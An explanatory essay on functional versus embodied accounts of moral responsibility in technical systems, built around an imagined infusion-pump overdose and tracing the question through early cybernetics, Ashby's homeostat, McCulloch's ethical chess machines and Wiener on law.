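# Can moral agency and moral responsibility be given a functional account in technical systems?

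## What are the two views of moral responsibility?

Someone is morally responsible for an action if others may fairly praise or blame them for it. Philosophers disagree about what makes someone responsible. On a functional account, responsibility depends on what a thing does in a system, regardless of what it is made of. On an embodied account, responsibility belongs to living agents, who have bodies, needs and feelings and can answer for their conduct. The disagreement concerns companies and machines as well as people.

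A nurse enters a rate of 10 millilitres an hour on an infusion pump, a device that delivers drugs into the body at a controlled rate. The pump's software registers the last keystroke twice and sets the rate to 100. An alert should appear for any rate above the hospital's limit for that drug, but a fault in a recent software update suppresses it. The nurse presses "confirm" without reading the number again. The patient receives ten times the right dose and suffers lasting harm.

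Both pump faults in this imaginary case come from real reports. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) describes the doubled keystroke, or "key bounce", with the same figures in *Examples of Reported Infusion Pump Problems*. The missing alert comes from the FDA's *Class 2 Device Recall Plum Solo Precision IV Pump* (2026), which covers 13,613 pumps and gives a software design change as the cause. People also make tenfold errors without any software fault. *Dose error reduction software in medication safety risk management* examined 21 error reports from a neonatal intensive care unit and found six misplaced decimal points, five of which led to ten times the intended rate. A patient could therefore suffer the same overdose and the same harm from a pump that worked correctly, but the answer to "who is to blame?" would be different.

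### Four questions about one overdose

Everyday English uses the word "responsible" to answer four questions about the overdose: which part caused it, whose task it was to prevent it, who must pay, and who is to blame. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart illustrated this with a story about a sea captain, quoted in the encyclopedia article *Responsibility*. The captain holds the winter storms responsible for the loss of his ship. The courts hold him criminally responsible for his negligence and legally responsible for the loss of life and property, and he is morally responsible for the deaths.

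Something is causally responsible for an outcome if it brought that outcome about, with or without fault. Storms and software can both be causally responsible. In *Unravelling Responsibility for AI*, Porter, Ryan and colleagues (2023) adapt Hart's scheme to machines and borrow a test from legal theory: a cause is a necessary element of a set of conditions that together suffice for the outcome. The doubled keystroke passes this test because, without it, the missing alert, the nurse's confirmation and the connected tube would not have been enough to cause an overdose. The confirmation also passes, as does the missing alert if the nurse would have heeded one. The test does not determine which cause mattered most.

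Role responsibility is having a task within an organisation or system. The nurse's task is to check the rate, the alert software's is to flag a high rate, and the manufacturer's engineers' is to test the update. Porter and colleagues divide role responsibility into tasks, legal duties and moral duties, and they allow AI systems only tasks. They also ask whether the assignment was reasonable, meaning clear, suited to the context, achievable, and free of conflict with the person's other duties. If a hospital makes one nurse the last check on every pump in a crowded ward, that assignment may be unreasonable even before anyone uses a pump.

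Legal liability determines who must pay or face punishment. In a negligence claim under common law, the patient would have to show that the defendant owed a duty of care, breached it, and thereby caused a harm of the kind the duty covers. But a party that did nothing wrong can also be liable. The hospital may have to pay for its nurse's negligence because it employs the nurse, and the manufacturer can be liable under strict product liability without proof of carelessness.

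To be morally responsible is to be a fit target of praise or blame for what one did. The answers to the other three questions do not settle whether something is morally responsible. A young child can cause an outcome without being open to blame for it, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility* points out. The related word "accountability" has two uses. Some writers use it to mean being the source of an act that others can assess and correct, which they distinguish from moral responsibility. In that sense a pump might be accountable, since engineers can find the fault in it and repair it. The philosopher Gary Watson, whom Porter and colleagues follow, uses "accountability" to mean liability to blame. He contrasts it with "attributability", which means that the act was the agent's own.

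Blame is also appropriate only when its target is a moral agent, a being whose conduct others can judge right or wrong as its own. Semler (2025), in *Moral Agency without Consciousness*, speaks of "a genuine source of moral action". Behdadi and Munthe (2020), in *A Normative Approach to Artificial Moral Agency*, take a moral patient to be a being that others can wrong. The nurse is both, while a newborn on the ward is only a moral patient. Most people would say the pump is neither, because switching it off doesn't wrong it and the overdose it gave was a malfunction rather than a wrongful act.

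### Control and knowledge

Philosophers usually hold that an agent is to blame for an act only if the agent had enough control over it and knew enough about it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility* (2018) illustrates the knowledge condition with an example. John presses a wall button that starts a treadmill Mary is standing on, and she falls and breaks an arm. If John took the button for a light switch, it seems wrong to blame him. The entry lists four things he might have to be aware of to be blameworthy: what he is doing, what makes it wrong, what may follow from it, and what he could do instead. Philosophers dispute the details of all four, and some deny that responsibility needs awareness at all. The nurse who keyed in 10 and saw no alert is in much the same position as John.

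Ignorance does not always excuse, though. In the real recall of 2026, the manufacturer wrote to its customers asking them to make every user aware of the fault. Suppose a manager at the imaginary hospital left such a letter unopened. The philosopher Holly Smith calls this kind of omission a "benighting act", because it leaves a person ignorant later, when they need the knowledge. Blame then shifts from the overdose to the unopened letter. But we can also ask whether the manager knew, at that moment, what ignoring the letter risked. Philosophers who keep asking this question about each earlier failure conclude that people are blameworthy far less often than we suppose.

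Accounts of control also differ. Porter and colleagues ask whether the agent could practically have chosen not to cause the outcome. John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza instead require guidance control, which means that the process that produced the act must be the agent's own and must be responsive to reasons. Reasons-responsiveness is, roughly, the capacity to recognise reasons and to act differently when the reasons differ. The nurse has this capacity, since a nurse who noticed the figure 100 would have stopped. The pump's output also varies with its input, but Fischer and Ravizza require receptivity to a range of reasons that includes moral ones, and no infusion pump has that. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility*, some philosophers count knowledge as a component of control, so the two conditions may not be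 separate.

Someone who fails a condition on one occasion has an excuse. The nurse may have an excuse for this overdose, but the ward can still demand care from the nurse tomorrow. Nobody can reasonably demand that the pump show regard for the patient, now or later, so it is exempt from blame altogether. Watson drew this contrast from the work of P. F. Strawson, who located blame in the reactive attitudes, such as resentment, gratitude and guilt, by which people hold one another responsible. Strawson wrote that we take an "objective attitude" toward exempt beings and manage or train them instead. If every person involved has an excuse and the machine is exempt, there is a responsibility gap, meaning that blame seems due for the harm but no one meets the conditions for it.

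Functional and embodied accounts can both exempt the pump from moral responsibility, but for different reasons. They therefore differ on whether a better machine might lose that exemption.

### What a functional account can claim

Functionalism is the view that certain things are what they are because of what they do. An alarm clock, for example, is defined by its job of waking a sleeper at a chosen hour, which a wind-up clock with a bell, a phone, or a hotel receptionist who rings the room can all do. Philosophers use the term multiple realisation for cases like this, where quite different things can carry out one function. But not every material can carry out every function; a clock made of butter, for instance, would not work.

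Functionalists about the mind extend the idea to mental states. They think a belief is a state with the right causal connections to the senses, to other mental states and to behaviour. Neurons are one way to have such a state, and there may be others. Behdadi and Munthe warn that the label has a narrower meaning in the debate about artificial moral agents, where a "functionalist" thinks that moral agency requires only certain behaviour and reactions. Opponents treat the same behaviour only as evidence of the capacities that matter. So a philosopher can be a functionalist about belief and still reject functionalism in this narrower sense.

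When the subject is responsibility, "functional account" can stand for at least three claims, and much confusion comes from treating them as one.

The role claim is that responsibility is a role that a system or group assigns to its parts. In *Delegating Responsibilities to Intelligent Autonomous Systems*, Dodig-Crnkovic, Basti and Holstein (2024) defend this claim for moral responsibility, which they regard as a role that people and machines share rather than an individual trait. On this view, because the hospital has given software part of the job of monitoring doses on the ward, the software bears part of the responsibility for safe doses. Dodig-Crnkovic and colleagues still assign ultimate responsibility for the whole system to the humans who design, oversee and update it. Anyone can accept the claim as an account of role responsibility, but it is contested whether having a task makes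 a system open to blame.

The capacity claim is that the capacities an agent needs before blame can fit are defined by what they do. Semler names four: intentional action, moral concepts, responsiveness to moral reasons, and moral understanding. She argues that a being could have all four without phenomenal consciousness, that is, without there being anything it is like to be that being. Desire is one of her examples. A teacher who wants a marker to write on a whiteboard need not feel anything in particular. On the account Semler favours, this want is a desire because it combines with beliefs to produce action. The functional account makes it only slightly easier for machines to qualify as responsible. The pump has none of the four capacities, and Semler does not commit to the view that existing AI systems have moral concepts.

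The practice claim is that when people hold one another responsible, their praise and blame regulate conduct. The philosopher Moritz Schlick held that asking who is responsible means asking where a motive must act to change behaviour. On this view, reprimanding the nurse makes sense if it leads the nurse to read the screen next time. Shouting at the pump makes no sense because it won't change what the pump does, though a software patch will. Manuel Vargas defends a more recent version that judges the whole system of blaming practices, rather than each reprimand, by how well it cultivates moral agency.

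Dodig-Crnkovic and colleagues combine the role claim with the practice claim and attribute both to the philosopher Daniel Dennett. The two are easy to separate, since a hospital can assign tasks to everyone on a ward and never blame anybody.

One can also accept the role claim and reject the capacity claim. Di Stasio, Buda and Primiero (2026), in *Criteria for a theory of functional responsibility for AI as sociotechnical systems*, do roughly this. They ascribe "functional responsibility" to anything, human or machine, that contributes causally to what a system does, and they want to trace each contribution to its level, from designers down to end users. They reserve moral responsibility for humans. In their view, moral agency implies intentionality and consciousness, and ascribing it to machines would let people shift their own responsibilities onto them. The alert software would thus be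 functionally responsible for the overdose, but no one could blame it. The position is consistent because functional responsibility is thin, adding little to causal responsibility beyond assigning each contribution to a level. Someone persuaded by Semler could instead accept the capacity claim and reject the role claim, saying that a being with her four capacities is a moral agent before anyone has given it a role.

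### The embodied account

The case for the embodied account starts from what happens when one person blames another. Someone who blames the nurse is addressing a person who can understand the blame and may feel shame or remorse, explain, apologise, and do better because the memory hurts. Behdadi and Munthe report two such arguments. The first is that a competent agent judges a situation partly through compassion, moral emotion and a conscious grasp of values, so a being without them would not see what the nurse sees. The second is that blame loses its meaning if its target can feel neither shame nor remorse.

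On the embodied account, the body matters because it gives an agent needs, and therefore a stake in what happens. An agent that has been in pain also has some idea of what an overdose is like for the patient. Deborah Johnson, a philosopher of technology, holds that a moral agent must cause an event with its body, and must do so because of its own desires and beliefs. She argues that computer systems do not meet this condition, however independently they run, because their intentionality comes from their designers. These requirements differ, so a conscious mind without a body, if one could exist, would satisfy some defenders of the embodied account but not others.

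On this view, multiple realisation does not settle whether a technical system can be morally responsible, because being answerable for a wrong depends partly on what sort of being did it. Similarly, a friend may do everything a sister does, and do it better, without becoming a sister. Software could give the patient a flawless apology without anyone being sorry.

*Asymmetric Communication* (2026) sorts the literature on AI and moral agency into views that would count machines with enough functional complexity as moral agents and sceptical views that require consciousness, understanding or intentionality. It observes that both camps take the question to be which properties the system has. The capacity claim and the embodied account share that assumption, but the role claim concerns what people have assigned, and the practice claim concerns what blaming achieves. A functionalist who holds only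 the practice claim may therefore have less in common with Semler than Johnson does.

### What would count against each view

The role claim faces a problem when the person assigned a role is not the person who deserves the blame. Porter and colleagues discuss the "moral crumple zone", in which the nearest human operator takes the blame for the failure of a whole system. If moral responsibility were only an assigned role, the nurse, whose job was to check last, would be to blame by definition, and the hospital could shift the blame by rewriting a job description.

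The hard case for the practice claim is one where blaming an innocent person would be useful. Punishing a blameless nurse, for example, might frighten the other staff on the ward into checking every screen. R. Jay Wallace objects that a theory based only on such effects leaves out the attitude involved in blame, which is directed at a particular person for a past wrong.

The capacity claim would fail if one of the necessary capacities required feeling. For example, if nobody could understand why it is wrong to cause pain without having felt pain, moral understanding would have a requirement that no description of its function captures.

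A responsible agent with no feelings would be strong evidence against the embodied account, and a company seems to be one. Porter and colleagues report that the prevailing view among philosophers is that institutions are moral agents, yet a pump manufacturer feels no remorse. The usual reply is that a company's members do, so a decisive case would need an agent with no conscious parts. A second difficulty is that the nurse's colleagues cannot inspect anyone's inner life, so they judge by what the nurse said and did. Functionalists such as Luciano Floridi and Jeff Sanders infer that moral agency consists in such observable features. A defender of the embodied account can answer that conduct is evidence of feeling but cannot replace it, and that the evidence is good in the nurse's case because the nurse and the colleagues have the same kind of body.

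## How did early cybernetics explain purpose?

Cybernetics began in the 1940s as the study of control and communication in animals, machines and societies. Its founders wanted to know how a thing made of ordinary matter can pursue a goal, a question they came to through work on anti-aircraft guns.

By 1940 aircraft flew at a considerable fraction of the speed of a shell, so gunners had to aim at where a plane would be when the shell arrived. In *Cybernetics*, the mathematician Norbert Wiener (1948) explains why a plane's past path holds some information about its future one, even when the pilot zigzags under fire. Too sharp a turn makes the pilot black out or breaks up the plane, the plane takes time to respond to its controls, and a frightened pilot tends to fall back on training. Wiener and the engineer Julian Bigelow worked out a theory of prediction and tried to design a device based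 on it, but the device "never worked very well", according to Asaro's *An historical essay on cybernetics*.

Since people aimed the guns, the designers needed a mathematical description of a person aiming. The idea that lasted was Wiener and Bigelow's conclusion that people steer their movements by feedback. Engineers had long used feedback. *The Engineering of Purpose* traces it to a water clock built in Alexandria in the third century BC, which worked much like the float valve in a toilet tank. According to Pickering, in *The Birth of Cybernetics*, the field began by extending the principle as far as it would go, to animals and to intentional human action. Wiener named the field in 1947 after the Greek word for a steersman, partly because ships' steering engines were among the earliest good feedback mechanisms.

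### The classification of 1943

The generalisation first appeared in *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (1943), a seven-page paper that the Mexican physiologist Arturo Rosenblueth wrote with Wiener and Bigelow. They define behaviour as any change in a thing with respect to its surroundings. That covers almost everything, so they narrow it down by a series of divisions.

"Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" (1943) first classifies behaviour by its source of energy. Behaviour is active if the object itself supplies the energy for it. A thrown stone's behaviour is passive because the thrower supplies the energy, and a soaring bird's is passive because the air does.

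"Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" calls active behaviour purposeful if it can be interpreted as directed to a goal, defined as a final condition in which the object reaches "a definite correlation in time or in space" with something else. On this definition, not all machines are purposeful. A roulette wheel is designed to be random. A clock serves its owner's purpose and runs in an orderly way, but its hands are not moving toward a final condition. A gun fires in the same way whether or not anyone has aimed it. The paper counts a torpedo with a target-seeking mechanism as purposeful because reaching the target is part of how it operates.

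"Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" admits that "may be interpreted", the phrase in its definition of purposeful behavior, is vague. It defends the idea of purpose by pointing to voluntary acts. When we decide to bring a glass of water to the mouth, the muscles follow without our choosing which of them contract, so the paper calls the purpose of a voluntary act "a physiological fact". This is a fair argument that people have purposes, but it doesn't show that a torpedo has one.

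Purposeful behaviour is feedback-controlled if signals from the goal change it while it is under way. A snake's strike at a frog is not feedback-controlled, because it is over before a nerve impulse from the eye could reach the muscles. Rosenblueth and colleagues also write that all purposeful behaviour may require negative feedback, which seems to contradict this example. Presumably they mean that the snake needs signals from the frog before the strike but not during it.

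Feedback-controlled behaviour may also be predictive. An amoeba follows the source that attracts it, while a cat runs toward where the mouse is going to be. Throwing a stone at a moving target takes second-order prediction, because the thrower must foresee the paths of both the stone and the target. "Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" suggests that humans may differ from other mammals partly in being capable of much higher orders of prediction.

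"Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" (1943) reserves the word "teleological" for purpose controlled by negative feedback. Teleology had a bad name in science because it seemed to need causes that come later than their effects, as if a homing torpedo were pulled along by its future hit. Feedback explains purpose without such causes. The torpedo turns in response to the signal it receives now, and its turn changes the next signal. Every cause comes before its effect, and the machine can be as deterministic as any other.

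### Feedback in numbers

Suppose a ship should be heading due north but points 10 degrees east of north. Each correction removes a fraction *k* of the error, so after *n* corrections the error is 10 × (1 − *k*)ⁿ degrees. The table gives the errors for a gentle helmsman and a violent one, with negative values for headings west of north.

| Corrections made | Error if *k* = 0.5 | Error if *k* = 2.5 |
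|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 |
| 1 | 5 | −15 |
| 2 | 2.5 | 22.5 |
| 3 | 1.25 | −33.75 |
| 4 | 0.63 | 50.63 |

The error shrinks toward zero for any *k* between 0 and 2. When *k* is 0.5, for example, the error falls below a tenth of a degree after seven corrections. When *k* is exactly 2, the ship swings between 10 degrees east and 10 degrees west forever. When *k* is 2.5, the ship swings further past north with each correction. A negative *k* makes each "correction" add to the error, which is positive feedback.

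Delay can also cause oscillation. If *k* is 1 and the compass reading is current, a single correction removes the whole error. Now suppose the ship has been 10 degrees off for some time and the reading is always one step old. The error then runs 10, 0, −10, −10, 0, 10 and never settles, because the helmsman keeps correcting an error that has already changed. Wiener describes a ship's steering engine oscillating in this way, which engineers call hunting, until it breaks down.

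If people steer their movements by feedback, they should sometimes hunt too. Wiener and Bigelow asked Rosenblueth whether there was any illness in which a patient reaching for something overshoots and goes into uncontrollable swings. He answered at once that there was one, called purpose tremor, which often goes with injury to the cerebellum, at the back of the brain. The patient shows no obvious disturbance at rest, but when lifting a glass of water, the patient's hand swings more and more widely as it nears the mouth, and the water spills. Rosenblueth and colleagues proposed that the main job of the cerebellum is to control the feedback in purposeful movement.

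Wiener and Bigelow had worked out the symptom before they knew of the disease, which makes it better evidence than an analogy noticed afterwards. Too little feedback also causes a disorder. In *tabes dorsalis*, a form of syphilis of the nervous system, patients lose much of the sense of where their limbs are, and Wiener notes that without that sense, or sight in its place, a person cannot pick up a pencil. Both disorders support feedback as an account of how the hand gets to the mouth, but they don't explain why the patient wanted a drink.

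### Two meanings of "functional"

The 1943 paper by Rosenblueth and colleagues uses "functional" in the opposite sense to today's debates. In the paper, the word refers to the study of a thing's inner organisation and structure, which their own method leaves out. They call that method "behavioristic" because it looks only at what goes into an object, what comes out, and how the two are related. They argue that machines and organisms fall into the same broad classes of behaviour, but that a functional study in their sense shows deep differences, such as the proteins in organisms and the metal in machines.

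The 1943 method would itself now be called functional, though only in the narrow sense that Behdadi and Munthe describe. Most functionalists about the mind would also want to know how a system's inner states affect one another, which the method does not cover.

### Ashby's homeostat

A torpedo can correct its course, but it can't change its method of correction if that method works badly. The British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby worked on this problem in *Design for a Brain* (1952), where he asks why learning usually changes behaviour for the better. A kitten that meets a fire for the first time may spit at it, stalk it or walk almost into it. Later it sits where the fire warms it without burning it, though no inborn reflex sets that distance.

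Ashby wanted a mechanism whose parts need no understanding of the task. His example is an engine driver who closes the throttle at a red light and opens it at a green one, using neurons that have no conception of a light or a train. Nor is any neuron's activity correct by itself. If the driver crosses to the other side of the cab, the same bend of the elbow that used to close the throttle now opens it.

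Ashby's solution relies on essential variables, the quantities that an organism must keep within limits to survive, such as body temperature. When one of them goes out of bounds, the system keeps changing its own settings, more or less at random, until the variable is back within its limits. Ashby called such a system ultrastable. Di Paolo (2006) describes it as having double feedback. One loop runs through the environment and corrects behaviour, and the other runs from the essential variables to the settings that determine how behaviour is corrected.

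In the ship example, let the essential variable be the heading error, with a limit of 30 degrees either way, and let the system start with the unstable *k* of 2.5. The third correction takes the error to −33.75, which is out of bounds, so the system draws a new *k*. If it draws 3, the error doubles to 67.5 and the system draws again. If it then draws 0.8, the error drops to 13.5 and then to 2.7, and the search stops, so the system has found a safe *k* without being given the safe values in advance.

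Ashby built a machine called the homeostat to demonstrate the principle. Asaro dates it to 1947 and describes four connected units that settled into a pattern of electrical currents able to resist outside disturbances. According to Strix Research's *Ashby Design for a Brain*, it had 390,625 (25⁴) possible wirings. When an experimenter disturbed it, the homeostat switched from one wiring to another until the critical variable was back "within desirable limits", as Principia Cybernetica Web's *Homeostat* puts it.

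Ashby takes "beneficial" to mean "survival-promoting", and he counts a system as adapted if its own essential variables stay within those limits. By that measure, an animal that keeps itself fed by starving its neighbours is very well adapted. The homeostat can discard behaviour that fails to keep its variables within the limits, but it cannot evaluate whether the limits are good.

### Taylor's objections

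The philosopher Richard Taylor attacked the 1943 definitions in *Comments on a Mechanistic Conception of Purposefulness* (1950). He noted that under the 1943 definition of behaviour, a perfectly still object "behaves" if the things around it move. The definition of a goal depends on "correlation", which the 1943 paper never defines. If any relation to any other thing counts as a correlation, whatever comes to a stop has reached a goal. Taylor also doubted that anyone could identify the goal of an inanimate process without implicitly relying on human purposes.

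Rosenblueth and Wiener replied in the same year. The Hungarian writer Edit Rózsahegyi goes through their examples in *A kibernetikai „belső cél" fogalom filozófiai tartalmáról* (1969), a study of the cybernetic idea of an inner goal. A clock that happens to stop at eleven has not reached a goal, because its final position doesn't explain how it ran before, whereas the source of a sound does explain the path of a torpedo that homes in on it. Rosenblueth and Wiener insisted that the designer's aims are irrelevant. They also imagined a car following a man along a road to run him down, and asked what important difference it would make to the analysis of the car's behaviour if mechanical sense organs and controls replaced the human driver.

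This excludes the clock, but other things that merely come to rest are harder to exclude. In *Goal-directed systems and the good*, Bedau considers a marble in a bowl, which returns to the bottom when pushed from any direction. It passes the usual systems tests for having a goal, yet nobody thinks it has one. Adding conditions tends not to help. For example, a pendulum with a steel bob hanging over a magnet meets the requirement that two independent forces restore the goal state. The 1943 paper can partly answer this objection, using a distinction that later versions of the theory gave up. The marble gets its energy from the push and from gravity, so its behaviour is passive, and the paper applies its test for purpose only to active behaviour.

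Bedau's second objection, which this defence does not address, is that a broken system that reliably ends up in the wrong state would count as directed to that state. Suppose the nurse's infusion pump uses feedback to hold the flow at its setting. After the doubled keystroke, it will hold the flow at 100 as steadily as it would have held it at 10, and nothing in its behaviour marks 100 as a mistake. We can call it a mistake only by appealing to what the nurse intended or what is good for the patient. Bedau concludes that no account of goals can be free of values. A defender can reply that the pump is in fact directed to 100, and that mistakes are a matter for the people who use it. That seems reasonable for pumps, but it leaves the theory with no notion of a wrong goal.

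### Goals that do not exist

The 1943 paper describes a goal both as a final condition and as something that sends out signals. Rózsahegyi reports that the philosopher Israel Scheffler saw a difficulty in this. The final condition does not exist until the behaviour is over, so it cannot send signals during the behaviour. The signals must come from an object that already exists, such as the ship that the torpedo is chasing.

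But the object cannot be the whole goal. Rosenblueth and Wiener themselves pointed out that a machine may use the same lamp to approach the light or to avoid it. And sometimes there is no object. A woman can spend an afternoon searching the house for a passport that her husband threw out last year. Her search clearly has a purpose, yet she is receiving no signals from the passport.

Wiener had a better formula in *Cybernetics*, where feedback works on the difference between a given pattern and the motion actually performed. The pattern can be present in the machine from the start, even if nothing in the world ever matches it. A thermostat set to 25 degrees in a house with a broken boiler still has its setting. In the same way, the woman has an idea of her passport and a wish to find it. Taylor took a similar approach in his answer to Rosenblueth and Wiener, tying purpose to belief and desire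 in a sense broad enough to include beliefs a person has never put into words.

This repair gives up much of the 1943 method, because to know what pattern a system is working to, we may have to look inside it, or at least assume inner states that do a certain job. Asaro credits the feedback loop with starting psychology's move from behaviourism to functionalism, and the missing passport example is one good reason for that move. Rózsahegyi argues instead that because people built the pattern into the machine, its goal makes sense only as part of what people are doing. This is true of the goal's origin, but it is less clear that the origin matters to what the goal is now, since evolution and upbringing put many of our own goals into us.

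### From goals to moral agency

The theory explains goal-directedness well enough for many purposes, and a moral agent presumably needs to be goal-directed. But if the car in the earlier example catches and kills the man, a human driver can be blamed and mechanical controls cannot, even though the same equations might describe the chase in both cases. So moral agency must depend on something that the equations leave out.

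The theory already includes part of what the human driver has, since feedback gives a kind of control and prediction gives some knowledge of what will follow. But nothing in it corresponds to awareness of what makes the act wrong. A driver can give up the chase on seeing that the man has done nothing to deserve it, while the steering mechanism can register only how far away he is, which it treats as an error to remove. To be a moral agent, a system would have to be able to judge whether the reasons for its goal were good and drop the goal if they weren't.

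Ashby's second loop is a step in that direction because it lets a system revise how it acts, but the essential variables that guide the revision stay fixed. A third loop could adjust those variables, but it would need its own standard for doing so. Warren McCulloch, a neurophysiologist who attended the 1942 New York meeting where Rosenblueth first presented these ideas, later wrote about machines he was willing to call ethical. The philosopher Hans Jonas thought the problem started much earlier, with the torpedo, which in his view serves a purpose but has none of its own.

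## What did McCulloch and Wiener say about ethics and machines?

A moral agent has to follow norms as well as pursue goals, so anyone who explains moral agency by feedback must also explain where the norms come from. In *Toward Some Circuitry of Ethical Robots*, McCulloch tried to explain where the rules of a game come from. He read the paper at a conference in New York in September 1952 and published it in 1956. Wiener also wrote about ethics in those years, but he mainly asked what happens to people's responsibility when they hand decisions over to machines.

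McCulloch starts by saying that science does not deal with good and evil, but he thinks it can observe what organisms and machines choose and look for the causes. He calls conduct "ethical" if it develops within a group and serves ends that the group creates, such as a game that nobody can play alone, and "moral" if it conforms to rules that someone has taught or revealed. Calling conduct ethical in this sense does not imply approval, since a gang's code of silence would also qualify.

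### Three kinds of chess machine

McCulloch imagines up to a hundred machines that play chess with one another by exchanging signals. Each has a feedback circuit that makes it look for an opponent and then try to win. He distinguishes three kinds of machine by how they come to obey the rules.

The ethical machine starts without the rules of the game. Its early moves are almost random, and its opponent quits when the machine makes an illegal one. Because the machine is built to keep playing, this counts as a failure. As in Ashby's homeostat, failure disrupts the machine's internal state, while success does not. McCulloch adds a memory of which moves led to which results, and cites an estimate that it would have to hold about 10¹³ bits. Over many games the machine stops making illegal moves, and the same circuits and memory then improve its play.

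A machine can learn from experience only if what it takes in can change what it does later. McCulloch finds this property in the Turing machine, Alan Turing's theoretical computer that reads and writes marks on a tape. Marks can also come from the outside world, and the same mark can serve as both data and an instruction. McCulloch concludes that a Turing machine can learn from experience as well as carry out deductions.

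The moral machine is programmed with the rules from the beginning, and McCulloch compares it to a man whose religion came to him by revelation or tradition. The virtuous machine needs no rules, because its builders have connected its parts so that it cannot make an illegal move. All three machines may play equally well. Someone reading the record of a game couldn't tell which kind had played it, so the machines differ in their history and construction, which the behaviouristic method of 1943 set aside.

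McCulloch calls only the ethical machine free, since its makers neither told it what it ought to do nor made it unable to misbehave. It can learn Go, checkers or any other game its society plays, but it can never be certain of the rules. For example, it will first conclude that nobody may move two pieces at once, then find it was wrong when an opponent castles, moving king and rook together. If its opponent cheats consistently, it will take the cheating to be one of the rules.

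He thinks people are all three. They are virtuous in whatever a mammal must do at once to survive, moral in what their families and teachers have instilled in them, and ethical only to the extent that life in a changing society has forced them to keep adjusting.

### What the chess machines leave out

This explains well how a learner could acquire a rule that nobody states. The learner needs only a wish to take part and partners who leave when it breaks the rule. No part of the machine has to contain the idea of a rule beforehand, just as no neuron in Ashby's engine driver had a concept of a train.

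The example of cheating shows the limit of the explanation. McCulloch calls it cheating even when both players always move a knight in some odd way and neither minds. That makes sense only if the opponent is breaking a rule, yet his definition of "ethical" rather invites the reply that the two are simply playing another game. The machine can learn what its opponents do and what they tolerate, but it has no way to assess whether they ought to.

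The opponents of McCulloch's machine also quit over losing moves, so forbidden and foolish moves affect it in the same kind of way. It could perhaps tell them apart statistically, if illegal moves always end the game and weak ones only sometimes do. Both would still be moves that deprive it of a game, so it has no reason to keep a rule that it could break without losing a partner. A child who learns that cheating is wrong also learns that the other player has a complaint. McCulloch's machine must treat other machines as things with appetites, even if it only wants to use them. He admits that this falls short of Kant's categorical imperative, which forbids treating others merely as means, and he settles for "an ethic of enlightened selfishness".

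The machines also have no way to make or accept excuses. If noise on the line turns a legal move into an illegal one, the opponent quits, and the failure disrupts the sender's internal state exactly as if it had tried an illegal move. If this happened between two human players, one would explain and the other would probably agree to go on. To do the same, the machines would have to distinguish what a player did from what it was trying to do, and they would need some way of asking. McCulloch had some of the concepts this requires. He opens his abstract with information theory's distinction between signals, which are true or false, and noise, which is neither. But he uses it to explain how machines handle information, and never applies it to a player who has been misunderstood.

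McCulloch's machines have norms and a sanction, but they do not blame, and none of them can answer for a move. He didn't claim otherwise, because he was writing about where norms come from.

### Values that run in a circle

In the same paper, McCulloch makes an argument about values that doesn't depend on chess. He denies that there must be a single scale on which all goods can be ranked. People often assume such a scale when they suppose that they could settle any conflict between goods by letting the lesser give way to the greater.

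McCulloch considers three incompatible acts, each controlled by its own circuit. Circuit A inhibits circuit B, so A takes precedence whenever both are active, and B inhibits C in the same way. If A also inhibits C, the result is a hierarchy with A at the top. But C could equally inhibit A, an arrangement he calls a heterarchy.

| Circuits competing | Winner in a hierarchy | Winner in a heterarchy |
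|---|---|---|
| A and B | A | A |
| B and C | B | B |
| C and A | A | C |

To put the heterarchy on a scale, we would have to give each act a number, with the winner of each pair getting the higher one. A's number would then be higher than B's, B's higher than C's and C's higher than A's. This is impossible, because A's number would have to be higher than itself, yet the animal chooses in a regular way. McCulloch says that six nerve cells are enough to build a creature with no highest good. The wiring between pairs does not determine what such a creature would do if all three acts were open to it at once.

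McCulloch reports two cases of circular preference. Male rats deprived of food and sex preferred food to sex, sex to avoiding a shock, and avoiding a shock to food. In his own work on aesthetics, people comparing three divided rectangles preferred the first to the second, the second to the third, and the third to the first. In an earlier paper, *Machines That Think and Want*, he admits that he threw these data away as inconsistent before he saw what they meant.

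Averages alone would be weak evidence, because a group can have circular preferences when none of its members do. McCulloch mentions an election like this. Ann, Bob and Cara sit in a circle, with Bob on Ann's right, Cara on Bob's and Ann on Cara's. Each prefers themselves first, then the neighbour on their right, then the one on their left. If only Ann and Bob stand, Ann wins with Cara's vote. Bob beats Cara with Ann's vote, and Cara beats Ann with Bob's. With the rectangles, though, McCulloch found circular preferences in individual subjects as well as in the average.

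McCulloch sees no reason to expect that a hierarchy would help an animal survive better than a heterarchy. The standard objection from economists is that someone with circular preferences might pay a little each time to exchange C for B, B for A, and then A for C, ending up with the original C and less money. This objection has some force against a trader, but a rat rarely faces such a sequence of offers.

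Circular values are a problem for any theory on which responsible people do what they have most reason to do, because every option in the circle loses to another. McCulloch describes a related predicament, in which someone must do each of two acts but cannot do both. He writes that God cannot forgive us for the one we leave undone, and concludes that "the machine inevitably goes to hell". Taken literally, this means that someone can be blamed for what nobody could have avoided, which the usual control condition on responsibility rules out. But the remark may not be literal. Powers (2020), in *The Cybernetic Origins of Life*, quotes a warning by the historian Steve Heims that McCulloch wrote in a literary style with loosely defined terms, and that his assertions about machines may be "poetic expressions". The warning applies better to the remark about hell than to McCulloch's circuits, which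 anyone could build.

### Wiener on law and punishment

Wiener came closest to a cybernetic theory of norms when he wrote about law. In *The Human Use of Human Beings*, Wiener (1950, revised 1954) defines law as ethical control applied to communication, especially when an authority is strong enough to enforce it. Law adjusts the "couplings" between different people's behaviour so that they avoid disputes or can at least settle them. Its first duty is therefore to be clear. A change of judge should not materially affect how a court reads a statute, and citizens should be able to work out their rights and duties in advance.

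Wiener gives an example of treaties made without a shared meaning. American Indians who had no concept of private property in land made treaties with white settlers. They meant to grant hunting rights, while the settlers, on the kindest reading of their conduct, thought they were buying the land outright. Wiener says that justice was impossible in these conditions, even apart from the settlers' greater power.

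Wiener applies the same standard to liability. If an employee's carelessness leads a firm to damage someone's property, he thinks it matters most that everyone knows beforehand who will bear the loss. A firm that knows it will have to pay can raise its prices a little and spread the loss over the community, so that nobody is ruined. This is a sensible account of who must pay, but it assumes the employee was careless without explaining what makes someone careless or open to blame.

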